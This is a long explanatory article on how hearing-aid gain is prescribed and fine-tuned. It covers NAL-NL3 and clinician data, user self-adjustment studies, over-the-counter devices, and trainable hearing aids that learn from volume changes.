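Later targets were corrected using data on users' preferences. In a 2006 study by Keidser and Dillon, which AudiologyOnline cites, 46% of participants found NAL-NL1 too loud and preferred more than 3 dB less. NAL-NL2 prescribes less gain than its predecessor, and HearingTracker's *NAL-NL3 and New Modules Introduced* lists further adjustments for sex, language, experience with hearing aids and whether the person wears one or two. Women tend to prefer less gain than men, and new users less than experienced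 ones. Speakers of tonal languages such as Mandarin get more low-frequency gain because they need to follow changes in pitch. These corrections narrow the group being averaged, but the woman in the café still gets a target for the average woman with her audiogram who is new to hearing aids.

The main alternative is the Desired Sensation Level (DSL) method, which Richard Seewald and colleagues introduced in the 1980s for children. DSL is designed to make speech audible at every frequency by compressing the range of incoming sound into the smaller range the listener can hear comfortably. Earlier versions were also meant to make each frequency as loud as it would be to someone with normal hearing. Byrne objected that people with normal hearing converse happily at very different loudnesses, so there was little reason to think normal loudness mattered in itself. DSL remains the most widely used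 method for children, who need more gain for soft sounds and, when very young, can't say or show which setting they prefer.

### What NAL-NL3 took from clinicians

NAL-NL3 was announced in 2025. In March 2026, the Danish manufacturer GN released the first fitting software to include it (GN, 2026). Hearing Australia, NAL's parent organisation, says manufacturers with more than 90% of the world market have licensed the formula, so a mistake in it would affect many hearing-aid users.

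NAL-NL3 has the same aim for speech in quiet as the earlier formulas, but it is based on different data. HearingTracker says that NAL-NL1 drew on about 300 participants and NAL-NL2 on about 1,000, while for NAL-NL3, NAL used neural networks to analyse millions of fittings. NAL has described the number of fittings as both "millions" and "hundreds of thousands". NAL also collected over 1,500 measurements in users' ears and more than 10,000 responses to ecological momentary assessment (EMA), short questionnaires that users filled in on their phones while they were in the situations they were asked about.

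Pádraig Kitterick, NAL's head of audiological science, says in HHTM's *Hearing Aid Fittings Get Smarter* (2025) that NAL got the records by asking clinicians in several countries which cases NAL-NL2 handled poorly, and that they kept naming the same few. They said it gave too much high-frequency gain to new users and too much low-frequency gain to people with reverse-sloping loss, who hear low sounds worse than high ones. They also said it gave too much gain to people with mixed loss, who have a problem in the outer or middle ear as well as damage to the inner ear. The records showed that for mixed loss, clinicians settled on a gain between the NAL-NL2 target and what they would have given for the inner-ear damage alone.

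NAL adopted these changes selectively, lowering high-frequency gain only where its model predicted little loss of intelligibility. It also returned to the old problem of maximizing intelligibility within a loudness limit, this time using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The new solutions were often closer to what clinicians were already fitting, so some routine fine-tuning may have been correcting errors in the old calculation. But NAL also took into account what clinics could achieve in practice, so the agreement isn't independent evidence that the clinicians were right.

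Bennett, Kitterick and Edwards, all of NAL, report in ENT & Audiology News that a trial of the new formula at 30 Australian sites, with more than 170 clients, showed "improved clinician usability and patient preference". They give no figure for how many clients preferred the formula, and NAL licenses it to manufacturers, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

NAL-NL3 also has two optional modules, which change the aim of the prescription as well as the prescribed gains. The Comfort in Noise module is for people who hear well enough in quiet but find restaurants exhausting. It lowers the gain for moderate and loud sounds. This need not reduce intelligibility, because noise already hides the softest parts of speech. Suppose speech in one band ranges from 15 dB below its average level to 15 dB above, and steady noise lies 6 dB below the average. The noise covers the bottom 9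 dB of the speech. If the whole range was audible in quiet, the hearing aid can lower the gain by up to 9 dB without making any more of the speech inaudible.

NAL tested the module with more than 40 experienced users. In loud laboratory noise, their word scores with it were within a percentage point or two of their scores with the standard prescription. They then took home hearing aids with both settings, without knowing which was which, and used a phone app to record which one they preferred wherever they were. In very noisy places, almost 70% preferred the module, and Kitterick describes the remainder as "more of a toss-up". Participants could presumably hear that one setting was quieter, so only its name was hidden from them, but they were judging it in real noise. NAL recommends the module as a second programme, added after the audiologist has set up the ordinary one. The woman could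 then switch to it when the café fills up and switch back when she leaves.

The Minimal Hearing Loss module is for people who struggle to follow speech in noise even though their audiograms are normal or nearly normal. NAL-NL2 gives them no gain. Kitterick estimates that 40 to 60% of new adult clients in Australia have minimal or no measurable loss, and most of those report significant difficulty. Kwok and colleagues, also writing in ENT & Audiology News, put the module's typical gain at 3 to 4 dB between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz when all thresholds are normal. This gain is meant to deliver the cleaner sound from the directional microphones and noise reduction into the ear. With a very open eartip, these users hear the hearing aid only over a narrow range of high frequencies and tend to call the sound "tinny". NAL therefore recommends a more closed eartip, which these users tolerate better in noise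 than in quiet.

### What a record of past fittings contains

Suppose an audiologist lowers the high-frequency gain by 4 dB and the user never comes back. The user may have liked the new setting, or may not have noticed the change, since most users can't hear a 4 dB difference in that band. The audiologist may make the same change for every new user, or the user may have stopped wearing the hearing aids. The record shows only the final setting, so a model trained on such records learns what clinicians tend to do for a given audiogram but can't distinguish these cases.

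More records average out random errors, but not a habit that many clinicians share. For instance, fitting experts treat "hollow" as a sign of too much low-frequency gain, but listeners mostly used the word when there was too little. If clinicians have followed the experts' rule, their records will repeat this mistake, and a model could learn it as if it were a preference.

Dispensers' habits can also have a large effect. *Characteristics of Older Adults Seeking Hearing Aids for the First Time*, a study in mainland China, found that 87.2% of those trying hearing aids received less gain than prescribed. The researchers think dispensers had probably turned the gain down to help people accept amplification at first, and they do not consider the settings optimal for the hearing loss. A model trained on those fittings would recommend low gain from the start, and the next dispenser might then turn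 it down again. NAL's intelligibility model gives some protection against this, but only for qualities it can measure.

In *Machine Learning-Based Hearing Aid Fitting Personalization Using Clinical Fitting Data* (2022), Mondol, Kim and colleagues tried to predict fine-tuned settings directly. They collected the records of 978 patients at a Korean hospital, each with an audiogram, the manufacturer's initial gains and the gains after an audiologist's adjustments. The adjusted gains varied more from patient to patient than the initial ones. The researchers took a neural network they had already trained on NAL-NL1 and NAL-NL2 targets, trained it further on 900 of the records and tested it on the other 78.

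The network's average error was 5.42% from the audiogram alone and 5.25% when it also had the patient's age, sex and ear, so those details seem to explain little of what the audiologists changed. Mondol and colleagues conclude that their network outperformed the manufacturer's software, which they say had an error of 5.47%. But their results list that figure as the network's error in predicting the manufacturer's own settings, so it doesn't show how far those settings were from the audiologists'. The study shows that a network can roughly imitate one hospital's audiologists, but no patient listened to the predicted settings, so we don't know whether patients would like them.

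### From the target to the ear

A target on a screen doesn't guarantee the right sound at the eardrum, because ear canals differ in size and shape and eartips leak by different amounts. A study in Hearing Review (2015) found that audiologists can't rely on manufacturers' software versions of NAL-NL2 to deliver the prescribed gain and should expect to make considerable adjustments. Baker and Jenstad (2017) note that professional guidelines in British Columbia and Ontario require a measurement in the ear.

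For this real-ear verification, the audiologist looks into the ear canal, slides in a thin tube connected to a microphone until its tip is close to the eardrum, and measures the level of speech played from a loudspeaker. She then inserts the hearing aid without moving the tube, switches it on and plays the speech again. The difference between the two measurements is the gain the user receives. If the level at 4,000 Hz rises from 45 to 63 dB for the man with the sloping audiogram, he is getting 18 dB instead of the prescribed 22.6, so the audiologist raises the gain in that band. With a compression prescription, she repeats the measurement for soft, ordinary and loud speech, because each has its own target. Finally, she plays a very loud sound to check that the output stays below the level of discomfort.

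Real-ear verification shows whether the hearing aid delivers the target, but the audiologist finds out whether the user likes that target at the fine-tuning visit, usually a few weeks later. Many people find it easier to say where they have trouble than what is wrong with the sound. On NAL's COSI questionnaire, clients write down the situations that matter to them and later rate how much each has improved. A new version, COSI 2.0, uses a language model to ask clients about those situations before the first appointment, including why they matter, and then to check its summary with them. Kitterick says that 40 to 60% of clients in early trials completed it, and that the great majority thought the summary matched their needs. An audiologist can learn from the summary that the woman wants to stop feeling left out at the café, but not how many decibels that takes.

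The rest of a careful visit might go like this. The woman says that her friend sounded tinny. The audiologist checks the hearing aid for blockages and the eartip for leaks, then measures the output again to avoid mistaking a faulty fit for a preference. If the output matches the target, the audiologist sets up an alternative with 6 dB more low-frequency gain, a change most users can judge. She plays several seconds of speech in café noise through each setting, asks whether the second is better, worse or no different, and repeats the comparison in the other order. If the woman keeps choosing the alternative, the audiologist checks that speech is still audible and stores the new setting, perhaps as a separate programme for cafés.

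### How far the average can go

Clinicians have good reasons to start from a target. New users often find amplified sound too loud and need time to get used to it, so a woman who chose her own gain on the first day might turn down the consonants she came to the clinic to hear. A prescription keeps them audible while she adjusts. The check on maximum output also protects her from painfully loud sound, and the audiologist gets a starting point much closer to a good setting than a random choice among a million settings. According to AudiologyOnline, a 2005 review found moderate evidence that prescriptions approximate the gain that patients, as a group, go on to use.

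But the evidence is about groups. Forty-six percent of people want at least 3 dB less than the formula gives them, and many of them will notice the difference, since listeners could hear a 2 dB change across all frequencies. Pang, Kitterick and Edwards acknowledge in *Why Do HCPs Need NAL-NL3* that two people with similar audiograms can differ greatly in how well they tolerate loud sound and cope with noise.

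One possible remedy is to test more than the audiogram. *Towards Auditory Profile-Based Hearing-Aid Fitting* describes a pilot study that sorted listeners into four profiles, and suggests that two of these groups might do better with a formula that restores normal loudness. NAL's researchers measured how finely people could separate sounds in frequency and in time, hoping to explain why some understood speech much better than others with the same thresholds. Once the researchers had allowed for the audiogram, these measurements explained little of the difference. For now, audiologists can find out how far a particular user departs from the average only by letting that user listen and choose.

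## What do users choose when they adjust the sound themselves?

A designer has to decide which controls to give the woman in the café for adjusting her own hearing aids. The simulated hearing aid in the Ear Machine app has nine compression bands, each with its own gain, compression ratio and maximum output, plus a 12-band equaliser, which makes 39 values to set. A slider for each would let her reach any setting, but she wouldn't know where to begin, and many of the sliders would make no difference she could hear. A volume control is much simpler, but it raises or lowers every frequency together, so it can't make a tinny sound less tinny.

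Hearing Review (2021) describes this trade-off in an article about a self-fitting hearing aid from Bose. The controls have to be simple enough for a layperson but still offer as many people as possible a setting that suits them. The article's measure of a product is "population coverage", the percentage of people who could find a setting close to their NAL-NL2 prescription. This is a reasonable minimum, but a user who dislikes her prescription needs settings further from it.

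### Two wheels or three pairs of arrows

An Ear Machine user turns two wheels on a touchscreen. The one labelled "loudness" changes all 27 compression settings at once, as Perry, Nelson and Van Tasell (2019) explain in *Listener Factors Explain Little Variability in Self-Adjusted Hearing Aid Gain*. The designers took audiograms from a large US health survey, worked out suitable settings for typical hearing losses, and arranged the settings along the wheel from mild loss at the bottom to severe loss at the top. As the user turns the wheel up, high-frequency gain rises faster than low-frequency gain, because most people with worse hearing have lost more of it at high frequencies.

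Turning up the second wheel, "fine tuning", raises the high frequencies and lowers the low ones, and turning it down does the opposite. Perry and colleagues put the boundary between high and low near 1,000 Hz, while an earlier paper by the same group puts it at 2,000 Hz.

If her friend's voice sounds tinny, the woman turns the "fine tuning" wheel down until the voice sounds right. She doesn't have to work out whether the high frequencies are too strong or the low ones too weak, because the wheel changes both. She can then correct the volume with the "loudness" wheel. But she can't make detailed changes, such as raising the gain at 2,000 Hz alone. If each wheel had 20 positions she could tell apart, she would have 400 settings to choose from, and she could get the sound she wants only if the designers had included it.

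Arthur Boothroyd and Carol Mackersie's Goldilocks software has up and down arrows for loudness, crispness (high-frequency gain) and fullness (low-frequency gain). Everyone starts from the same setting, the NAL-NL2 prescription for a typical mild-to-moderate loss, so the software doesn't need an audiogram. The user sees one control at a time, starting with loudness. She raises it until the sound is "too much", lowers it until it is "too little", and then finds the level that is "just right". She does the same for crispness, returns to loudness if she wants to, and then adjusts fullness. Finally, all three controls appear together for any last changes.

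In *Hearing Aid Self-Adjustment* (2020), Mackersie, Boothroyd and Garudadri tested this procedure with 24 experienced hearing aid users. All of them tried other settings before choosing one. On average, they tried a range of 17 dB in loudness and 9 dB in each of the other two controls. The first adjustment in quiet took 41 presses and about four and a half minutes, and the second took half as long. Some participants had trouble hearing what the "fullness" control did, probably in part because low frequencies leak past the eartip.

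*Evaluating and optimizing hearing-aid self-fitting methods using population coverage* points out that both systems let people choose only from settings the designers fixed in advance. The tested version of Goldilocks also kept the compression ratio at 1.4 for everyone. A user's final setting is therefore the best one she found among those available, and she might have preferred one that neither system can produce.

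### Thirty people in a simulated restaurant

In *Self-Adjusted Amplification Parameters Produce Large Between-Subject Variability and Preserve Speech Intelligibility*, Nelson, Perry and colleagues (2018) gave Ear Machine to 30 people aged 59 to 78 with mild to moderate hearing loss, 12 of whom were new to hearing aids. One of the researchers worked for Bose, which supplied the equipment.

The participants sat in a room with 48 loudspeakers, which played recordings of three restaurants at lunchtime, a steady noise, or a quiet conference room. A woman's voice came from in front of them at 65 dB. The SNR was +5, 0, −5 or −10 dB. Participants held an iPod that was both microphone and control, turned the wheels until the voice was as clear as possible, and tapped a star to finish. Each person made 34 adjustments, two in every condition, and always started from their own NAL-NL2 setting.

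Participants chose very different settings. At high frequencies, their choices ranged from about 38 dB below the prescription to 16 dB above it, and at low frequencies from 23 dB below to 24 dB above. In quiet, 41 of the 60 adjustments ended with less high-frequency gain than prescribed and 19 with more. Participants also tended to add low-frequency gain in quiet, choosing 6.8 dB on average, compared with the prescribed 2.4 dB.

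As the noise got louder, participants generally chose less gain. The choice of restaurant mattered little, changing the average gain by less than 1.5 dB. But participants' choices still differed widely at every noise level, so an automatic reduction programmed into every hearing aid to suit the average participant would have been wrong for many others.

The Goldilocks users differed widely too. After their second adjustment in quiet, their gain ranged from 14 dB below the prescription to 5 dB above it at low frequencies, and from 7 dB below to 17 dB above at high frequencies. Their average gain was up to 5 dB above the prescription at high frequencies, whereas most Ear Machine users went below it. The two groups had different hearing losses, experience, equipment and starting points, so neither average is good evidence of what hearing aid users in general want.

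Nelson's participants understood speech about as well with the gain they chose as with the prescribed gain. Seventeen of them came back and repeated sentences they heard in quiet and in steady noise, using each setting. The average scores were similar at every noise level, and in more than 80% of cases a person's two scores were within 10 percentage points of each other.

Perry (2019), in the dissertation *Self-adjustment of Hearing Aid Amplification*, explains why such different gains could give similar scores. In a noisy restaurant, the noise limits how much speech a person can hear, whatever the gain. In the quiet room, speech at 65 dB was loud enough for people with mild to moderate loss to understand nearly all of it with either setting. Gain matters more when speech is soft. Perry found that with softer speech, people's preferences were related to how well they understood it, which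 suggests that they were listening for clarity as well as comfort. The result at 65 dB therefore doesn't show that users can safely choose any gain when speech is softer or their hearing loss is severe.

### Can anyone predict what a person will choose?

If an audiologist could predict these choices from a patient's file, the patient wouldn't need to make them. Perry and colleagues looked for predictors in the data from the same 30 people. They considered age, sex, hearing thresholds, experience with hearing aids, the acoustics of the ear, tolerance for background noise, and the time spent adjusting.

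Adding the main traits to a statistical model explained another 10% of the variation in how far people departed from their prescription at high frequencies, and another 5% at low frequencies. Consistent differences between people accounted for more than 40% of the variation in both cases, so the traits left most of those differences unexplained. Noise tolerance and ear acoustics, tested separately, each explained less than 1%.

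At an SNR of +5 dB, people with less than two years' experience with hearing aids chose 9.4 dB less high-frequency gain than prescribed, compared with 2.7 dB less for the others. But the less experienced people also had better hearing, and the researchers couldn't separate the effects of experience and hearing. Men chose slightly less high-frequency gain than women, the opposite of the correction in NAL-NL2, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

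Mackersie and colleagues also found no useful predictor among age, sex, education, experience, cognitive score and dislike of loud sounds. The hearing aid manufacturer WSA compared two styles of sound processing in two studies with a total of 276 participants. According to HearingTracker, the company concluded that clinicians essentially could not predict preferences from hearing loss, age, lifestyle or experience.

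Participants took their hearing loss into account. Nelson's participants with worse hearing chose more gain, but this is weak evidence because they started from a prescription that already gave them more. The Goldilocks results are more convincing because everyone started from the same setting. That setting fell further short of the prescription for people with worse hearing, but after participants adjusted the sound, the gap between their setting and the prescription no longer depended on their hearing loss. People with worse hearing had therefore turned the sound up more, without knowing what an audiologist would have prescribed.

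### How much one adjustment is worth

In Nelson's experiment, a person's two adjustments in the same condition differed by an average of 5.6 dB at low frequencies and 6.9 dB at high frequencies. About 55% of second adjustments were within 5 dB of the first, and 81% were within 10 dB. Goldilocks users set the overall level more consistently. In quiet, 21 of the 24 came within 5 dB of their first choice, but only 16 did in noise.

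The most extreme choice in Nelson's data shows that a single adjustment can mislead. At an SNR of −5 dB, one participant chose less high-frequency gain than anyone chose in any other trial, and understood very little speech with it. The same person's other adjustment in the same noise had 16.6 dB more high-frequency gain. An algorithm that saved only that extreme setting would have treated as a preference something this person did not repeat in 34 adjustments.

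Averages are much steadier than single adjustments. Each participant made eight adjustments at each noise level, two in each of four noises. When the researchers averaged these, a participant's departure from the prescription at 0 dB SNR closely predicted the departure at +5 dB, with correlations of 0.92 at high frequencies and 0.95 at low ones (1 would be a perfect match). When they compared individual first and second adjustments, the correlation was only 0.64. So the participants had stable preferences, but each adjustment measured them imprecisely.

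*Variability of self-adjusted gain characteristics* (Kursun, Shola and colleagues, 2025) is a study of this variability. Twenty older adults with mild to severe hearing loss listened to continuous speech in background noise and adjusted six frequency bands by moving a finger on a touchscreen. Each person made 30 adjustments in one procedure. The researchers tested two screen designs that translated finger positions into gains differently.

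The chosen gains varied most at 4,000 and 8,000 Hz, and least at 1,000 and 2,000 Hz. Kursun and colleagues infer that the middle frequencies matter more to people's preferences. The participants may also have had trouble hearing changes at high frequencies, since listeners in earlier experiments needed nearly twice as large an increase in the high band as in the middle band to notice a difference. In either case, a user's final gain at 8,000 Hz is weaker evidence of what she wants than her gain at 1,000 Hz.

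Averaging reduces random error in a predictable way. If single adjustments vary around a person's preference with a standard deviation of σ (a measure of their typical spread), the average of n independent adjustments has a standard error of

σ / √n

If single adjustments have a standard deviation of 4 dB, the average of four has a standard error of 2 dB, and the average of 16 has a standard error of 1 dB. For most of Kursun's participants, the error shrank slightly more slowly than this formula predicts. Their preferences may have drifted a little during the session, or each adjustment may have influenced the next. But the averages did converge, which suggests that the participants had a preference.

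A learning algorithm should therefore treat an adjustment as evidence about the user's preference, with a margin of error that differs between bands. Suppose the woman in the café leaves the gain 3 dB lower at 1,000 Hz and 6 dB lower at 8,000 Hz. A careful algorithm would apply most of her change at 1,000 Hz but less of it at 8,000 Hz, where her choice is least reliable, and wait to see if she makes the same adjustment again. It should also not count six bands as six separate pieces of evidence. Kursun and colleagues found that the gains in several neighbouring bands were correlated, perhaps partly because one finger was controlling all six.

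Nelson's participants averaged less than a minute per adjustment, so the woman could make four adjustments in less time than ten paired comparisons in a noisy café would take. With a σ of 4 dB, the average of her four adjustments would typically be off by about 2 dB. That is accurate enough for most purposes, because listeners can rarely hear an error of that size in one band.

*Feasibility of hearing aid gain self-adjustment using speech recognition* tested a method in which the user makes many small adjustments with a single knob. In each trial, the knob changes the gains in a direction the computer has picked at random, such as raising two bands and lowering the other four. The user has up to 15 seconds to find the best point, and the next trial starts from there with a new direction. In simulations, the error fell quickly over the first 20 trials, and the average of the last 40 trials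 was closer to the true preference than the final trial was.

The procedure worked less well with real listeners than with simulated ones. When ten young adults with normal hearing completed the 50 trials twice, at least a week apart, their two results typically differed by 10 to 15 dB across the six bands. Real people may not have one fixed preference, as the simulated listeners did. These participants also didn't need amplification, so they may have had little reason to prefer one setting to another. Still, averaging within a session can give a precise estimate of a preference that changes by the following week.

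### The pull of the starting point

Averaging also doesn't reduce an error that pushes every adjustment in the same direction. The setting a user starts from can cause such an error. Mueller, Hornsby and Weber (2008) measured the effect of the starting setting in *Using Trainable Hearing Aids to Examine Real-World Preferred Gain*.

Mueller and colleagues gave 22 experienced users hearing aids that gradually learned an overall gain from the way each person used the volume control. Each participant wore them for two periods of 10 to 14 days, one starting 6 dB above the NAL-NL1 target and the other 6 dB below it, in random order. If the starting point made no difference, each person should have ended up at about the same gain both times.

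The final gains were about 9 dB apart on average, compared with 12 dB at the start, so participants had closed only a quarter of the gap. The size of the hearing loss, the hours of use and the kinds of places people visited did not significantly affect how far they ended up from the target.

The 9 dB figure comes from only 12 of the 22 participants. Mueller and colleagues left the other 10 out of most of the analysis because those participants may have reached a limit of the hearing aids' range. According to Perry and colleagues, that range was 16 dB, centred on the starting point. Participants could therefore set the hearing aids anywhere from 2 dB below the target to 14 dB above it from the high start, and from 14 dB below to 2 dB above from the low start. The two ranges overlapped by only 4 dB, so someone who wanted 5 dB less than the target could not have reached that level from the high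 start.

This limit probably explains some of the results for the people who were left out, but not the 9 dB gap among the other 12. If all 12 had fixed preferences and reached them from both directions, they would have ended up in the 4 dB overlap. However, leaving people out may have exaggerated the effect. Those who changed the volume most were the most likely to hit a limit, so the remaining 12 may have been people who didn't change it much.

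A wide range of acceptable settings could also produce the gap. Suppose a user is happy with anything from 5 dB below the target to 4 dB above it, and stops as soon as the sound falls within that range. She stops at +4 dB from the high start and at −5 dB from the low start, a difference of 9 dB. Mackersie and colleagues think their participants may also have been choosing different points within an acceptable range. But users may still prefer some acceptable settings to others. Mueller's participants rated loudness as more appropriate, and were more satisfied with it, when they had started below the target. Many of them might have preferred a quieter sound in the other trial as well, if they had kept turning the volume down.

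Users may also have adapted to the setting they were given. After ten days with louder sound, a user may come to hear it as normal, so the starting point would have changed the preference. A researcher could test this by having people adjust from both starting points within an hour. If adaptation is the cause, the gap between the settings they choose should shrink.

Finally, adjusting takes effort. Participants in Nelson's laboratory typically moved each wheel only four times per trial, even though adjusting was their only task. Someone talking to a friend has less attention to spare and may leave a slightly loud hearing aid alone. Knoetze, Manchaiah and colleagues (2025) report in *Gain Analysis of Self-Fitting Over-the-Counter Hearing Aids* that, in studies of people with prescription hearing aids, only 15 to 20% asked for changes when they had the chance.

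### Getting closer to the preference

Nelson and colleagues knew about the effect, so they started every trial at the participant's prescription. This made the trials comparable, but it may have pulled everyone's choices towards the prescription. If so, participants' real preferences varied even more than their recorded choices.

A designer can also start each adjustment from a different random setting, so that no single start dominates the average. How well this works depends on why people stay near the start. If the woman stops at the edge of an acceptable range, starts above and below it will lead her to opposite edges, and the average will be close to the middle. But suppose she has one preferred gain, 8 dB below the target, and always moves only a quarter of the way towards it:

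- Starting at +6 dB, she is 14 dB away, moves 3.5 dB and stops at +2.5 dB.
- Starting at −6 dB, she is 2 dB away, moves 0.5 dB and stops at −6.5 dB.

The average is −2 dB, which is still 6 dB too high. An algorithm that had recorded both starting points could correct this. The starts were 12 dB apart and the results 9 dB apart, so she must have moved a quarter of the way to her preferred setting each time. Multiplying the average by four gives the right answer, −8 dB. It also multiplies any random error by four, so a reliable estimate would take many more adjustments.

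It is better to get people to explore more in the first place. Goldilocks does this by asking them to go past the point they like in both directions before they choose. On average, its users ended up well away from the generic starting point, with more output at every frequency above 500 Hz. Their speech recognition also improved. They could recognise 85% of speech sounds in words at about 54 dB, compared with 64 dB before they adjusted anything. Mackersie and colleagues didn't vary the starting point, though, so we don't know how much it still influenced users' choices.

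They recommend at least two adjustments. Participants whose first setting was far from the prescription tended to move back towards it the second time, by up to about 5 dB. This could mean they had learned to use the controls better. But some such movement would happen even without learning, because an unusually extreme first choice is often partly random error, and the next is likely to be less extreme.

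Controls also need a wide enough range. In earlier studies that Perry and colleagues review, people used all of a 16 dB range, and some reached the limits of a 32 dB one. Ear Machine can provide up to 40 dB of gain at low frequencies and 50 to 60 dB at high ones, although in practice acoustic feedback causes whistling below those levels. Five of the Goldilocks users had problems with feedback, and most of them had severe high-frequency loss and wanted more gain than the prescription gave them. A wide range also makes it easier to choose an extreme setting by mistake, so it works best when users adjust the sound repeatedly.

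### What people get from over-the-counter hearing aids

People who buy a self-fitting hearing aid over the counter adjust it without a researcher to explain the controls. To find out what gain they end up with, Knoetze and colleagues asked 43 adults in South Africa to each set up two of six devices with a phone and the manufacturer's instructions. Only five had used hearing aids before. Participants could ask a researcher or relative for help if they got stuck. The researchers then measured the sound in participants' ears and compared it with the NAL-NL2 target.

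All six devices gave less gain than the target on average.

| Device | Below target, soft speech (55 dB) | Below target, average speech (65 dB) | Below target, loud speech (75 dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP Hearing PRO | 9.3 dB | 7.2 dB | 6.3 dB |
| Jabra Enhance Plus | 9.8 dB | 8.1 dB | 6.6 dB |
| Lexie B2 | 9.3 dB | 7.2 dB | 5.5 dB |
| Lexie Lumen | 7.3 dB | 7.0 dB | 6.6 dB |
| Soundwave Sontro | 11.7 dB | 10.4 dB | 7.9 dB |
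| Sony CRE-C10 | 8.3 dB | 7.2 dB | 5.9 dB |

The differences between devices were not statistically significant, but with only 13 to 15 people per device, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The match to the target was much worse at high frequencies. For average speech, 76% of measurements at 250 Hz were within 5 dB of the target, compared with 17% at 4,000 Hz.

The gains that Knoetze and colleagues call "user-selected" depended partly on the device, which supplied the starting point and the range of settings. Its position in the ear also affected how much sound reached the eardrum. With the HP device, the average shortfall was 3.9 dB in the left ear and 10.5 dB in the right. Few people would deliberately choose such a difference between ears, so a poor fit or set-up problem seems more likely. Self-fitting doesn't necessarily lead to low gain. *Over-the-counter hearing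 aids and integrated health-monitoring sensors* (2026) summarises a month-long field trial in which people who adjusted the sound with two wheels chose an overall gain within 1.8 dB of what audiologists had selected.

The researchers also followed 15 new users in Colorado, each with one of three of the devices, for about a year. For average speech, the gain was 5.7 dB below the target in the first few days and 5.3 dB below it after 12 to 15 months. Neither this change nor the changes for soft and loud speech were significant. Three people dropped out early because they felt little benefit, and only ten were measured at the end, so the results apply mainly to people who were content enough to keep going.

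Knoetze and colleagues conclude that people made few further adjustments after the initial set-up. They suggest that over-the-counter devices could raise the gain gradually, as new users get used to amplified sound. But an average can stay the same when one person turns the sound up and another turns it down. The researchers also did not record what people changed in the app, so they would have missed temporary changes between visits, such as someone turning their hearing aids down in a café and back up at home.

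## How does a hearing aid learn from adjustments made in daily life?

If the woman turns down ordinary hearing aids in the café, they usually return to their stored setting the next time she switches them on, so she has to adjust them on every visit. Trainable hearing aids learn the change and eventually make it for her. Dillon, Zakis, McDermott and Keidser described the idea in a 2003 patent. In a 2006 article, Dillon and colleagues predicted that users would need fewer appointments because they could do much of the fine-tuning themselves in the places where they had trouble.

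### From votes to a rule

Zakis built the first working trainable hearing aid for a doctorate at the University of Melbourne, and Zakis, Dillon and McDermott published the results in 2007. *Trainable Hearing Aids in Practice* (Walravens, 2019) describes a body-worn device with three frequency channels, a knob and a voting button. At first the knob changed the volume. After the first vote it raised or lowered the middle frequencies relative to the others, and after the next vote it changed the balance between low and high frequencies. Users did not know what the knob was changing. They turned it until they liked the sound, then pressed the button, and did this at least three times in each new place.

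With each vote, the device stored the chosen gains and the SNR, both overall and in each channel. Once it had enough votes, it estimated how the user's preferred gain depended on the SNR and began to apply the estimate. A simplified rule for one channel would be a straight line:

change in gain = a + b × SNR

Suppose the woman votes for no change in a living room where the SNR is +10 dB, and for 4 dB less gain in a café where the SNR is 0 dB. The line through both votes has a = −4 and b = 0.4. In a restaurant with an SNR of +5 dB, the device would lower the gain by 2 dB, although she has never voted there. With dozens of votes, the device would use the line that comes closest to all of them, so one odd vote would have little effect.

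Eighteen people with mild to severe hearing loss trained the device, and 14 reached the intended 150 votes within four weeks. On average they lowered the gain, especially at middle and high frequencies and in noise. Thirteen then switched between their trained setting and the prescription in their own surroundings and voted for the better one, without knowing where either setting came from. Ten had a statistically reliable preference, nine of them for the trained setting.

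Part of this advantage could have come from noise reduction, because users could train the device to turn down noisy channels and the prescription didn't do this. Zakis therefore switched off the trained noise reduction and repeated the comparison with eight people whose trained settings had used a lot of it. All eight still voted more often for their trained setting, seven of them reliably.

The device seems to have learned a general preference for less gain more than separate preferences for different places. Zakis counted the trained noise reduction as substantial if the gain changed by at least 3 dB when a channel's SNR differed from the overall SNR by 10 dB. The noise reduction met this criterion in only 17% of cases in the low-frequency channel, 36% in the middle one and 14% in the high one. A lower fixed gain might have satisfied many of these users nearly as well.

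### A little further on each visit

The first commercial trainable hearing aids, in 2006, learned only the starting volume. They averaged the user's volume changes in each listening programme and used the result the next time she switched the device on. By 2010, Siemens's SoundLearning 2.0 sorted the surroundings into six classes (quiet, speech in quiet, speech in noise, noise, car noise and music) and learned separate gains for each class in four frequency bands.

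SoundLearning 2.0 also factored in how loud the sound was when the user made an adjustment. If a user repeatedly turned down loud sound, the device lowered the gain for loud sound and left the gain for the softest sound unchanged. This raised the compression ratio, so users could train compression with an ordinary volume control.

Trainable devices usually apply changes in small steps. As a simplified example, suppose the woman wants 4 dB less gain in the café than prescribed. On each visit, the device moves 30% of the remaining way towards the setting she chooses. The offset is the change the device has learned to make by itself.

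| Visit | Change she has to make | Device's offset afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.0 dB | −1.2 dB |
| 2 | −2.8 dB | −2.0 dB |
| 3 | −2.0 dB | −2.6 dB |
| 4 | −1.4 dB | −3.0 dB |

After n visits the offset is −4 × (1 − 0.7ⁿ), which passes 90% of the way on the seventh visit.

The device could copy her first choice, but single adjustments are unreliable. If her choices vary around −4 dB with a standard deviation of 4 dB, a device that moves 30% of the way toward each new choice will eventually have an offset that averages about −4 dB, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 dB. Moving only 10% of the way would reduce that standard deviation to 0.9 dB, but the device would need 22 visits to get 90% of the way to −4 dB, or about five months for someone who goes to the café once a week.

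Slow learning also depends on the user to keep making corrections. Suppose the woman reaches for the control only when the sound is at least 3 dB off. She makes one change, and on her second visit the sound is 2.8 dB too loud, so she leaves it alone. The device's offset stays at −1.2 dB, less than a third of the change she wanted. This is another way the starting point can influence the final setting, as it did when Mueller and colleagues had people train from above and below the target.

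Another problem arises when one class covers situations in which the user wants different things. Suppose the woman also has dinner with her sister, who speaks softly, in a restaurant that the hearing aid puts in the same speech-in-noise class as the café. There she wants 4 dB more than the prescription. If she alternates between the two places, starting with the café, the learned offset after each visit is −1.2, +0.4, −0.9 and +0.5 dB. The opposite changes nearly cancel out, and the device never learns either preference. At the first dinner she even has to turn the sound up by 5.2 dB instead of 4, because the device has just learned to turn it down. An audiologist who looked only at the learned offset would see a value near zero and might conclude that the prescription suited her.

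More classes would separate some of these situations, but each class would receive fewer adjustments. A user who makes nine adjustments a week across six classes makes only one or two per class on average, and fewer in places she rarely visits.

### What people gained from training

*Real-Life efficacy and reliability of training a hearing aid* (Keidser and Alamudi, 2013) describes the fullest test of a commercial system. Its 26 participants, whose median age was 79, wore prototypes that could learn compression settings in four frequency bands and six sound classes. They used the NAL-NL2 prescription for three weeks, then spent three weeks training the aids from that starting point. For the final two weeks, they alternated between the prescribed and trained settings from day to day and rated their satisfaction in a diary.

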